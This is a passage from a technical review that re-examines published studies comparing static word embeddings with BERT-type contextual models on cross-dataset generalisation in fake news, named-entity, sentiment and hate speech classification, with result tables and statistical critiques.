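The consequences for comparing embeddings are worse. Four datasets make twelve pairs of source and target, and the competition data are part of six. If BERT were truly five points better than word2vec on every pair, reversing the competition labels would make it appear five points better on six pairs and five points worse on the other six, so its average advantage would be zero. The error would therefore produce the finding that no word representation generalises best, even if one did. It also casts doubt on the conclusion that style measures suffered less than other features on the competition data,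 because if the labels were reversed, a higher score there means that the classifier transferred less well.

### A second fake news test

The later study, *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2025), avoids this problem. Hoy and Koulouri trained on about 21,000 articles from the NELA collection, which labels each article by the reliability of its publisher. They tested on web pages shared on Facebook, which fact-checkers had labelled one by one. The test samples were balanced, with 500 fake and 500 true pages, so random guessing would score 0.5. They again compared word2vec with frozen BERT-base, this time using seven classifiers.

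| Classifier | word2vec, NELA | BERT, NELA | word2vec, Facebook | BERT, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
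| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

BERT and word2vec had the same average on the Facebook pages. Word2vec was ahead under three classifiers, BERT was ahead under two, and they tied under two. BERT's average drop was smaller, 23 points against 26, but only because it started lower. BERT did best with the LSTM, which reads an article's vectors in order, and word2vec did best with logistic regression. With each embedding's best classifier on the target, BERT was one point ahead, 0.68 to 0.67. The paper's text gives 0.62 as the accuracy of the LSTM on BERT vectors, but its results table lists that figure under word2vec.

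BERT's 0.99 accuracy on NELA poorly predicted this result. Hoy and Koulouri kept all the text on each web page, including text outside the article, and NELA's labels depend only on the publisher. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising websites. An LSTM on BERT vectors may have been better at this, which would explain why its 11-point lead over the word2vec LSTM on NELA shrank to 6 points on Facebook. Fine-tuned BERT reached 1.00 on NELA and 0.68 on Facebook, where the best frozen version scored the same.

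The change in labelling rules probably limits all of these models. Unreliable publishers also print true stories, and a classifier that has learned to recognise such publishers will label those stories fake. A small neural network using word counts weighted by rarity, with no pretraining, reached 0.70, slightly above every BERT and word2vec model.

### Named entities in new genres

Named entity recognition, which classifies single words instead of whole texts, gives a very different result. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) trained an LSTM-based tagger on the 2003 news collection. They tested it on OntoNotes, which covers six genres from broadcast news to telephone conversations, and on WNUT, which consists of tweets and online comments. They mapped the entity types of both datasets onto those of the news collection and averaged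 the results of five training runs for each embedding.

Besides GloVe and BERT-large, they tested ELMo, a contextual model from 2018 that runs LSTMs over the text in both directions. ELMo's first layer builds a vector for each word from its letters alone. That vector is the same in every sentence, so the first layer is a static embedding. In this table, GloVe is also paired with letter-based vectors, which the tagger learns from the source data. Scores are F1 over all entities.

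| Test data | GloVe + letters | ELMo, first layer only | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source news collection | 89.9 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes: broadcast news | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| OntoNotes: telephone conversation | 79.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| OntoNotes: broadcast conversation | 80.4 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| OntoNotes: newswire | 77.0 | 79.6 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| OntoNotes: web text | 69.2 | 75.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
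| OntoNotes: magazines | 70.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
| OntoNotes: all genres | 77.9 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| WNUT | 27.2 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 37.6 |

BERT led GloVe by only 0.6 points on the source, but by 7.1 on OntoNotes and 10.4 on WNUT. It also dropped less from the source to OntoNotes, by 5.5 points against GloVe's 12.0. On this task BERT generalised better by every measure, and the benchmark understated its advantage. The lead varied by genre, from 2.1 points on broadcast news to 11.7 on magazines. It was 7.7 points on newswire, which is close to the training data, so the lead did not simply grow with distance from the source.

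ELMo's full model and its first layer share the same pretraining, so comparing them shows how much of such a lead comes from context. Adding the contextual layers raised F1 by 1.1 points on the source, 2.9 on OntoNotes and 3.4 on WNUT, so context helped more on new data. But replacing GloVe with ELMo's first layer, also a static embedding, raised F1 by 0.8, 2.6 and 10.4 points on the same datasets. About three quarters of ELMo's lead over GloVe on WNUT's tweets and comments therefore came from better static vectors. GloVe had no vector for around 20% of the words in WNUT's entity names, compared with 3% in OntoNotes. ELMo's first layer avoids this problem by building vectors from letters.

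Taillé and colleagues also replaced the tagger's LSTM with a single linear layer, so the classifier could no longer learn to use context from the labelled data. The F1 of plain GloVe, without the letter-based vectors, then fell from 89.3 to 81.5 on the source and from 27.1 to 18.9 on WNUT. For BERT and ELMo, removing the LSTM lowered F1 on the source but slightly raised it on WNUT, from 37.6 to 38.4 for BERT and from 41.0 to 42.4 for ELMo. An LSTM trained on a single news collection may learn uses of context that are too specific for tweets, while BERT and ELMo learn context in pretraining from far more varied text.

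These results qualify Arora and colleagues' finding about unseen words. In the source collection, plain GloVe again handled new words almost as well as BERT, scoring 81.1 to BERT's 82.2 on names that were new to the tagger. On new names in OntoNotes, BERT scored 73.5 and GloVe 57.4, but the gap there was only 1.4 points for names that had occurred in training. New words seem to hurt GloVe much more when the surrounding text is also unfamiliar.

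The comparison is not perfectly even. Taillé and colleagues let training adjust the GloVe vectors but kept BERT and ELMo frozen, which could have hurt GloVe on words missing from the source. BERT-large also represented each word with 4,096 numbers, while GloVe used 300. Above all, the label of a single word often depends on its neighbours. "Washington", for example, can be a person, a place or an organisation. A review usually contains several words that indicate its sentiment, so a classifier can misread one and still label the review correctly. Context should therefore matter less for classifying whole texts, and the 7-point lead on OntoNotes is probably a poor estimate of BERT's advantage in text classification.

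### Static vectors made from a transformer

ELMo's first layer shows why a better static embedding is a useful control. Model2Vec and similar methods can make such an embedding from almost any BERT-type model. Researchers can then compare it with the parent model, or with GloVe or fastText. The comparison with GloVe or fastText mostly shows the value of better pretraining, because both embeddings are static.

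Model2Vec starts with vectors from a parent model, BGE-base, and adjusts them so that their average over a text is close to the parent's vector for the whole text. It then compresses the vectors and multiplies each by $\alpha/(\alpha + p(w))$, where $p(w)$ is the word's frequency and $\alpha = 0.001$. A word that makes up 5% of all text keeps about 2% of its length, while a word that occurs once in a million words keeps 99.9%. Common words such as "the" therefore contribute little to the average.

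Wada and colleagues, in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, start from words in context. For each of 150,000 words, they collect 100 sentences that contain it, run these through the parent and average the word's vectors. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to averaged sentence vectors. They discard the first few directions and keep the next 256 or 512. In the last step, the static vectors learn to reproduce the parent's judgements of which sentences are similar. For a batch of $B = 128$ sentences, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of sentences $i$ and $j$. A softmax turns the similarities into weights,

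$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/0.05}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/0.05}}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}^{\text{parent}} \log p_{ij}^{\text{static}}$$

The loss is lowest when both models give the same weights. This step needs no labelled data. At the end, each word has one vector, and a text's vector is again an average of its word vectors.

Wada and colleagues tested several such embeddings on the twelve English classification datasets of MTEB, a benchmark that trains simple classifiers on fixed text vectors. Averaged fastText vectors scored 59.1.

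| Parent | Parent's score | Static vectors made from it | Share of the parent's lead over fastText that the static vectors recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 67.3 | 64.7 | 68% |
| BGE-base | 75.5 | 66.2 (Model2Vec) | 43% |
| GTE-base | 77.2 | 67.3 | 45% |

So static word vectors derived from these contextual models keep roughly half of the models' advantage over fastText. The remaining 3 to 10 points depend on the contextual models' layers. Studies that attribute the whole difference between BERT and GloVe or fastText to context probably overstate its effect, at least in-distribution. These shares are rough because the vectors differ in length and vocabulary, and the contextual models had also been trained on labelled sentence pairs.

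Wada and colleagues did not train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for distilled static embeddings. It would be easy to run by training the same linear classifier on fastText, the distilled vectors and the frozen parent, then comparing all three on the target dataset. If the distilled vectors did as well as the parent there, context would have added little to generalisation.

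The effect of removing the discarded directions should also be tested under domain shift. Wada and colleagues found that the first direction largely reflects style, with casual words such as "haha" and "omg" at one end. Its values correlated at −0.63 with human ratings of the formality of 960 emails. Removing it could make a classifier less sensitive to a move from, say, newspaper articles to tweets. However, Wada and colleagues report that discarding the leading directions often lowers in-distribution classification scores, perhaps because style helps to predict the label in many datasets.

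## Comparisons of whole models on planned shifts between datasets

Someone choosing a classifier usually compares complete systems, such as a convolutional network on GloVe and a fine-tuned BERT. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, did this on shifts they built deliberately. (BERT is a transformer.) They used metadata to split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon product reviews by category. They also paired two similar datasets, SST-2, which has short excerpts from professional film reviews, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by amateurs. They built similar shifts for sentence similarity, reading comprehension and natural language inference.

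The static systems used word2vec or GloVe embeddings, combined by an average, an LSTM or a convolutional network. A bag-of-words model, which uses only word counts, was a baseline. The transformers were BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers and chose the static systems' settings by their in-distribution scores. Any difference between GloVe and BERT could therefore come from BERT's use of context, or from differences in pretraining text, model size or fine-tuning.

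They mainly conclude that pretrained transformers lose much less performance on new data than older models do, but the detailed results are more mixed. For Amazon reviews and natural language inference, they published scores only for transformers, so their comparison of GloVe and BERT in text classification covers only the film and restaurant reviews.

### Film reviews

These are the accuracies on the two film datasets, in percent:

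| Model | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDb | IMDb to IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| word2vec, average | 81.4 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| word2vec, LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| word2vec, convolutional | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| GloVe, average | 80.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 77.5 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| GloVe, convolutional | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
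| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

From SST-2 to IMDb, the GloVe convolutional network dropped by 3.8 points and BERT-base by 4.4, though BERT still scored 6.5 points higher on IMDb. The difference between the drops is too small to mean much, because an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.8 points even with 2,000 test reviews. As a share of the accuracy above chance, GloVe's drop is slightly larger, at 10.9% compared with 10.5% for BERT.

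From IMDb to SST-2, BERT did better on both counts. This direction is more informative because the two models were nearly tied in-distribution, at 91.0% and 91.8%. BERT's lead grew from 0.8 points on IMDb to 7.6 on SST-2, so comparing the models only on IMDb would have given little reason to use BERT.

Since Hendrycks and colleagues trained every model on both datasets, the table also gives the target drop, which compares the transferred model with the same kind of model trained on the target:

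| | GloVe convolutional | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDb, source drop | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| SST-2 to IMDb, target drop | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| IMDb to SST-2, source drop | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| IMDb to SST-2, target drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |

(The source drops come from unrounded scores.) GloVe's small drop from SST-2 to IMDb is misleading. IMDb is the easier dataset for the GloVe network, presumably because a long review contains more clues than an excerpt, and this hid most of the loss from poor transfer. The network scores 81.0% on IMDb when trained on SST-2 and 91.0% when trained on IMDb. From IMDb to SST-2, most of GloVe's large drop reflects the difficulty of SST-2, and its target drop is only half a point worse than BERT's. The target drops still include any effect of differences in training set size.

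As in Arora and colleagues' tests, the network on top of a static embedding strongly affects the score. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, word2vec scored 83.0% with a convolutional network and 63.7% with an LSTM. Averaged GloVe vectors did about as well as the bag of words, which has no pretraining.

This pair of datasets is no longer a demanding test. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on SST-2, and its accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.3% on IMDb.

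### Restaurant reviews and the size of the noise

In the Yelp results, GloVe overtook BERT when the cuisine changed. When both models were trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants, BERT-base scored 90.4% on other reviews of Chinese restaurants and the GloVe convolutional network scored 89.0%. On reviews of American restaurants, BERT scored 88.8% and GloVe 90.2%.

Whether this means anything depends on the number of test reviews and training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues state neither, but the scores give a good hint. Of the 176 accuracies they published for Yelp, all but one are multiples of 0.2 points, as one would expect from a single run on 500 reviews. An average over several runs would usually fall between these steps. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ reviews, the standard error is

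$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is more than GloVe's lead of 1.4.

The two models classified the same reviews, so their scores are not independent, and comparing them review by review would be more precise. On 500 reviews, BERT made 56 errors and GloVe made 49. This gap of seven would be statistically significant only if BERT also made almost all of GloVe's errors, which is unlikely for such different models. BERT's in-distribution lead of 1.4 points also amounts to seven reviews.

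After training on Chinese restaurants, GloVe was also ahead on Italian and Japanese ones, by 1.4 and 0.2 points. All three comparisons use the same two trained classifiers, so these two results do not independently confirm the first. The BERT classifier trained on Chinese restaurants may have been a poor one. It scored lower on each of the other three cuisines than any other BERT-base classifier, while DistilBERT and BERT-large, trained on the same cuisine, showed no such weakness. The opposite reversal occurred after training on American restaurants, when GloVe led by 0.4 points in-distribution but BERT led on all three other cuisines, by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

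Averaging over all four source cuisines and all twelve shifts removes some of this noise:

| Model | Same cuisine | Other cuisines | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.4 | 82.9 | 2.5 |
| GloVe, average | 85.9 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 89.0 | 87.6 | 1.3 |
| GloVe, convolutional | 90.2 | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| DistilBERT | 91.1 | 91.6 | −0.6 |
| BERT-base | 91.3 | 90.5 | 0.8 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 90.9 | 0.9 |
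| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.9 |

BERT-base led the GloVe convolutional network by about one point on both kinds of data, and their scores dropped by almost the same amount (again computed before rounding). The choice of network on top of GloVe mattered far more, since the convolutional network scored 7.4 points higher on other cuisines than the averaging model.

A change of cuisine is a mild shift. In *SSMBA*, Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) rebuilt the Yelp split with 2,000 test reviews per cuisine and ten seeds. Their task was harder, predicting one to five stars, and their networks had no pretrained word vectors. Even so, when the cuisine changed, average accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.3% for an LSTM and from 65.1% to 64.5% for a convolutional network. An effect of about one point is hard to measure with single runs on 500 reviews, and a difference in that effect between two models is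 even harder to measure.

### Why sentence similarity is a different case

GloVe's worst failures in the study come from judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, which is not a text classification task. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and human ratings, multiplied by 100, so 100 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Each cell gives the in-distribution score and then the OOD score.

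| Source and target | GloVe, average | GloVe, convolutional | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions to video captions | 61.2 → 6.1 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 |
| Video captions to image captions | 66.8 → 11.1 | 87.4 → 51.9 | 92.4 → 85.8 |
| Headlines to news paraphrases | 53.4 → 25.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 |
| News paraphrases to headlines | 50.9 → 7.0 | 46.2 → 30.6 | 78.8 → 73.0 |

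Averaged GloVe lost nearly all its performance on three of the four shifts, but the GloVe vectors themselves have some use for this task. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared sentences by their averaged GloVe vectors without training on similarity ratings, and got a correlation of 58.0 on the full benchmark that these four datasets come from. Averaged BERT vectors reached only 46.4, and BERT's classification token 16.5. Reimers and Gurevych used rank correlation because they consider Pearson correlation badly suited to the task, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, a fall from about 58 without training to 6 after training on the wrong captions suggests that the training caused the drop. *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2015) found that word averaging far outperformed LSTMs on similarity data from new domains,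 although LSTMs did very well on sentiment.

BERT has a further advantage here that it lacks when classifying a single text. The static systems turned each sentence into a separate vector and measured the angle between the two. BERT processes both sentences together, so self-attention can compare them word by word. Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model to score the similarity of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, once with both arguments in the same input and once with a separate vector for each. With all topics in the training data, the two versions scored almost the same, at 74.8 and 74.1. When they were trained on two topics and tested on the third, they scored 57.2 and 50.7, so processing the arguments together added 6.5 points on a new topic.

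The drop from 61.2 to 6.1 is real, but it is poor evidence about how GloVe would do in sentiment analysis or spam filtering. Judging sentence similarity means comparing two texts, and no single word indicates that they are similar. A review classifier has only one text to read, and words such as "awful" mean much the same in most reviews.

### Model size, distillation and pretraining text

Hendrycks and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT, trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, and found that larger models did not have smaller drops in accuracy. BERT-large dropped by 5.3 points and BERT-base by 4.4. BERT-large was still 0.8 points more accurate on IMDb, so the finding is not a reason to choose the smaller model.

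They also concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, but the evidence for this is weak. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, which is how DistilBERT came from BERT. Their evidence comes from a reading comprehension task built from news articles, scored by the percentage of answers that match exactly. When the models moved from CNN to *Daily Mail* articles, DistilBERT's score fell from 45.0 to 34.8 and BERT-base's from 53.2 to 46.7, so DistilBERT's drop was 3.6 points larger. But a DistilBERT trained on *Daily Mail* articles reached only 36.7 on them, and BERT-base 48.2, so the target drops are nearly the same, at 1.9 and 1.5 points. In the other direction, DistilBERT's target drop was smaller, 1.1 points against 1.4. DistilBERT also beat BERT-base on other cuisines in the Yelp data.

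The evidence that diverse pretraining text helps is somewhat better. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT-large, dropped by 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, while BERT-large dropped by 5.3. From IMDb to SST-2, RoBERTa dropped by 3.4 points and BERT-large by 4.3. On Yelp their drops were equal. RoBERTa's pretraining also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

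The amount of training text cannot explain BERT's advantage over GloVe, because Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe had about 280 times as much. The diversity of the text probably cannot explain it either, because this version of GloVe was trained on web pages, which are more varied than the books and Wikipedia articles used for BERT. BERT's ability to store how words combine seems more important. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the pretraining task may also improve robustness, but they did not test this.

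They reject the idea that higher accuracy alone makes transformers more robust, because more accurate models do not reliably lose less accuracy when the dataset changes. The near-tie on IMDb supports them, since higher accuracy on IMDb cannot explain BERT's large lead on SST-2.

### Confidence on unfamiliar text

A classifier that fails on new data does less harm if its confidence also falls, because a person can then check the doubtful cases. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, then gave them texts from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated texts and measured the share of film reviews it also flagged. A random detector would flag 95% of the reviews. On average, the threshold flagged 77% for averaged GloVe, 63% for the GloVe convolutional network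 and 33% for BERT-base.

BERT was clearly better at this, but it still wrongly flagged one in three reviews, which is too many for most uses. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of false alarms, since RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on SST-2 but wrongly flagged 43% of reviews. Because the foreign texts were mostly not reviews, the test does not show whether BERT's confidence would fall on reviews from another source, where a wrong label is a more realistic danger.

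### Protest news and product reviews

In the master's thesis *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations for Text Classification* (2020, online in 2023), Büyüköz used less familiar data and trained each neural model with five random seeds. In one task, classifiers trained to recognise reports of protests in Indian newspapers were tested on newspapers from China. In the other, classifiers trained to recognise sentiment in film reviews were tested on product reviews. The contextual models were ELMo and DistilBERT. The baselines were two classifiers based on word counts, naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine. The table gives macro-F1 scores; those for the contextual models come from keeping their weights frozen and training a small neural network on their output.

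| Model | India | China | Relative drop | Films | Products | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 80 | 73 | 9% | 78 | 57 | 27% |
| Support vector machine | 79 | 64 | 19% | 77 | 62 | 19% |
| ELMo | 83.6 | 75.2 | 10% | 78 | 63.6 | 18% |
| DistilBERT | 83.8 | 76.8 | 8% | 79 | 66.8 | 15% |

DistilBERT had the highest score and the smallest relative drop in both tasks. On sentiment, all four models scored within two points of each other in-distribution, but DistilBERT led the baselines by 5 to 10 points on product reviews. As with the film datasets, the contextual model's advantage was larger than it appeared on the benchmark. Büyüköz did not test a GloVe model and acknowledges this gap, so the thesis shows an advantage only over word counts.

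The drops on protest news are a poor measure of transfer, because protests made up 22% of the Indian articles but only 5% of the Chinese ones. DistilBERT's F1 for the protest class fell from 75 to 56. If its precision and recall on the Indian articles were both 75%, the change in class frequency alone would have lowered its F1 to about 49. DistilBERT may therefore have recognised protests in the Chinese newspapers at least as well as in the Indian ones. For the support vector machine, the same calculation gives a fall from 67 to 39, but its actual F1 was 30, which suggests poor transfer.

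Some of the differences between models are also uncertain. Büyüköz compared ELMo with naive Bayes by a randomisation test, which measures how often a gap at least as large as the observed one arises when the two models' predictions are swapped at random. On the Chinese newspapers, the gap in macro-F1 was not significant ($p = 0.54$), but the gap in F1 for the protest class was significant. On product reviews, ELMo was significantly better than the support vector machine. Büyüköz combined the $p$-values from different seeds with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest ones, so these tests are biased towards finding a difference.

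The original BERT, frozen and with the same small network on top, scored 75.0 on product reviews, 8 points above DistilBERT. On protest news from the Chinese newspapers, it scored only 69.0, below naive Bayes. Because of memory limits, Büyüköz had cut BERT's input to 150 tokens per article, while naive Bayes was given 256. DistilBERT scored 1 to 6 points higher with 256 tokens than with 150, so the shorter input may explain why BERT scored below naive Bayes.

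Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on transfer. With 150 tokens per article, fine-tuning ELMo raised its score on the Indian newspapers from 81.4 to 83.0 but lowered it on the Chinese ones from 76.6 to 72.2, as would be expected if fine-tuning fits the model too closely to its source. On sentiment, ELMo's score instead fell from 78.0 to 76.2 on film reviews and rose from 63.6 to 69.0 on product reviews. For DistilBERT with the same small network and its full input, fine-tuning changed the OOD scores by about a point or less.

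## Cross-dataset tests on hate speech and other social media text

Hendrycks and colleagues split Yelp reviews by cuisine and used reviewers' star ratings as the labels throughout, so the labelling rules hardly changed between cuisines. In a cross-dataset test, researchers instead train a classifier on one existing dataset and test it on another that other people collected and labelled. This is closer to what happens when a forum installs a ready-made hate speech filter, but it is less controlled because topic, style, class frequency and labelling rules can all change at once.

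The datasets rarely use the same labels. One may separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, while another has only "racist or sexist" and "neither". Researchers therefore merge or delete classes until the labels match, and these choices can affect the score more than the embedding does. Many papers call such tests "cross-domain", but according to *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, the two datasets need not cover different kinds of hate.

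### Six transfers among three collections of tweets

Malik, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, compared GloVe with BERT-type models on three collections of tweets, called Davidson, Founta and TSA. Davidson has 24,783 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled hateful, offensive or neither. Founta has about 100,000, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. TSA comes from a practice competition and has about 32,000, of which 7% are racist or sexist. To reduce Davidson and Founta to two classes each, Malik and colleagues deleted Davidson's offensive tweets and Founta's spam, and merged Founta's hateful and abusive tweets into one class.

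The transformers were a two-layer Small BERT and the small version of ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT but pretrained on a different task. Malik and colleagues put two classifiers on GloVe and on each transformer, a convolutional network and a dense network with one hidden layer. Each cell gives the convolutional network's score first, then the dense network's.

| Source → target | GloVe, macro-F1 | Small BERT, macro-F1 | ELECTRA, macro-F1 | GloVe, weighted F1 | Small BERT, weighted F1 | ELECTRA, weighted F1 |
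|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → Founta | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Davidson → TSA | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Founta → Davidson | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Founta → TSA | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
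| TSA → Davidson | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| TSA → Founta | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.50 |

The transformers lead in four of the six transfers. Their lead is largest when trained on Founta and tested on Davidson, at 22 to 33 points of macro-F1, although on Founta itself they lead GloVe by only 2 or 3 points. From Davidson to Founta, GloVe with a convolutional network comes first by 4 points. From TSA to Founta, the two kinds of embedding perform about equally well.

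Most of these scores are so low that it helps to know what guessing would give. Suppose a classifier ignores the text and assigns class $i$ to a random share $q_i$ of the posts, while a share $\pi_i$ really belongs there. Its precision for that class is $\pi_i$ and its recall is $q_i$, so

$$F1_i = \frac{2\,q_i\,\pi_i}{q_i + \pi_i} \le \frac{q_i + \pi_i}{2}$$

The shares $q_i$ sum to 1 over all classes, as do the shares $\pi_i$, so the right-hand sides also sum to 1. With $K$ classes, the macro-F1 of a guesser is therefore at most $1/K$, apart from luck, which is 0.50 for two classes.

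By this standard, the transformers learned something useful for the target in only three transfers, and they beat GloVe in all of them: Davidson to TSA, Founta to Davidson, and TSA to Davidson. GloVe exceeds 0.50 only twice, with scores of 0.54 and 0.55. So when GloVe beats the transformers from Davidson to Founta, its lead is small and the transformers are doing no better than guessing.

The transformers' lead when trained on Founta and tested on TSA means little for the same reason. The published recall figures imply that the GloVe convolutional network flagged about 42% of TSA's tweets and ELECTRA 8 or 9%. Each model flagged hateful tweets at almost the same rate as harmless ones. ELECTRA gets a higher F1 because it flags fewer tweets in a dataset where few are hateful. Weighted F1 exaggerates this advantage. ELECTRA scores 0.86 on this measure, while a filter that flags nothing would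 score 0.90 on TSA.

Comparing drops would be even more misleading here. The score falls from 0.71 on TSA to 0.47 on Founta for the GloVe convolutional network, and from 0.88 to 0.43 for the ELECTRA one. GloVe's drop is 21 points smaller, but neither model can detect abuse in Founta.

The ranking of the two transformers also depends on the test dataset. After training on TSA, ELECTRA scores 1 or 2 points higher than Small BERT on TSA but 4 or 5 points lower on Davidson. Choosing a model by its benchmark score can therefore lead to the wrong choice even when both models are contextual.

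### Other differences between the GloVe and transformer classifiers

Malik and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage partly to larger pretraining corpora. This cannot be right, because they used the Twitter version of GloVe, which was pretrained on about eight times as much text as BERT was, and on the same kind of text as the test data.

Malik and colleagues left a strong BERT model and a strong GloVe model out of the transfer tests. BERT-base was among the best models in-distribution. GloVe with a bidirectional LSTM had a macro-F1 of 0.63 on Founta with all four classes, compared with 0.52 for GloVe with the convolutional network and 0.59 with the dense one. They report a learning rate of 0.00002 for their neural networks, which is normal for fine-tuning BERT but very low for training a new network on top of GloVe, so the GloVe models may have needed more training. They give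 one score per model and no variation between training runs, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

GloVe's score of 0.48 when trained on Founta and tested on Davidson is odd, because it is no better than guessing. A dense network that scores 0.90 on Founta should recognise some of the same slurs in Davidson, especially since the creators of both datasets searched for tweets with words from the same online lexicon, Hatebase. Static embeddings can transfer better than this. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, report that in a study by Wiegand and colleagues, fastText classifiers trained on Founta, Wikipedia comments and a third dataset all scored above 70 F1 on one another's data.

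A programming error could produce such a result. A GloVe classifier receives each word as a row number in the lookup table, so if the program renumbers the words for the target dataset, the classifier looks up the wrong vectors. BERT's fixed vocabulary prevents this mistake. There is no direct evidence that it happened, but Malik and colleagues published their code, so someone could check. Until someone does, the 22-to-33-point gap is weak evidence about how much better BERT generalises.

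### The same tweets under different labels

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also trained on Davidson and tested on Founta. Their fine-tuned BERT-base reached a macro-F1 of 0.92, while the transformers of Malik and colleagues scored 0.49 to 0.50. With training on Founta and testing on Davidson, the results roughly agree, at 0.76 for Swamy and colleagues and 0.77 to 0.81 for Malik and colleagues.

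The likely reason is that the two studies treated Davidson's 19,190 offensive tweets differently. Swamy and colleagues counted them as positive examples, along with the hateful ones. Malik and colleagues deleted them but kept Founta's abusive tweets, which make up 85% of the positive class in that dataset. Their classifiers therefore learned to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones but were tested on finding mostly abusive tweets. Swamy and colleagues also had a larger model and over four times as much training data, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even with mismatched labels, a score no better than guessing is surprising, because a classifier that has learned slurs should still find some abusive tweets.

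Swamy and colleagues tested BERT on every combination of four Twitter datasets. Besides Davidson and Founta, they used Waseem, with labels for racism and sexism, and OLID, with labels for offensive language. These are the macro-F1 scores, with in-distribution results on the diagonal:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
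| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

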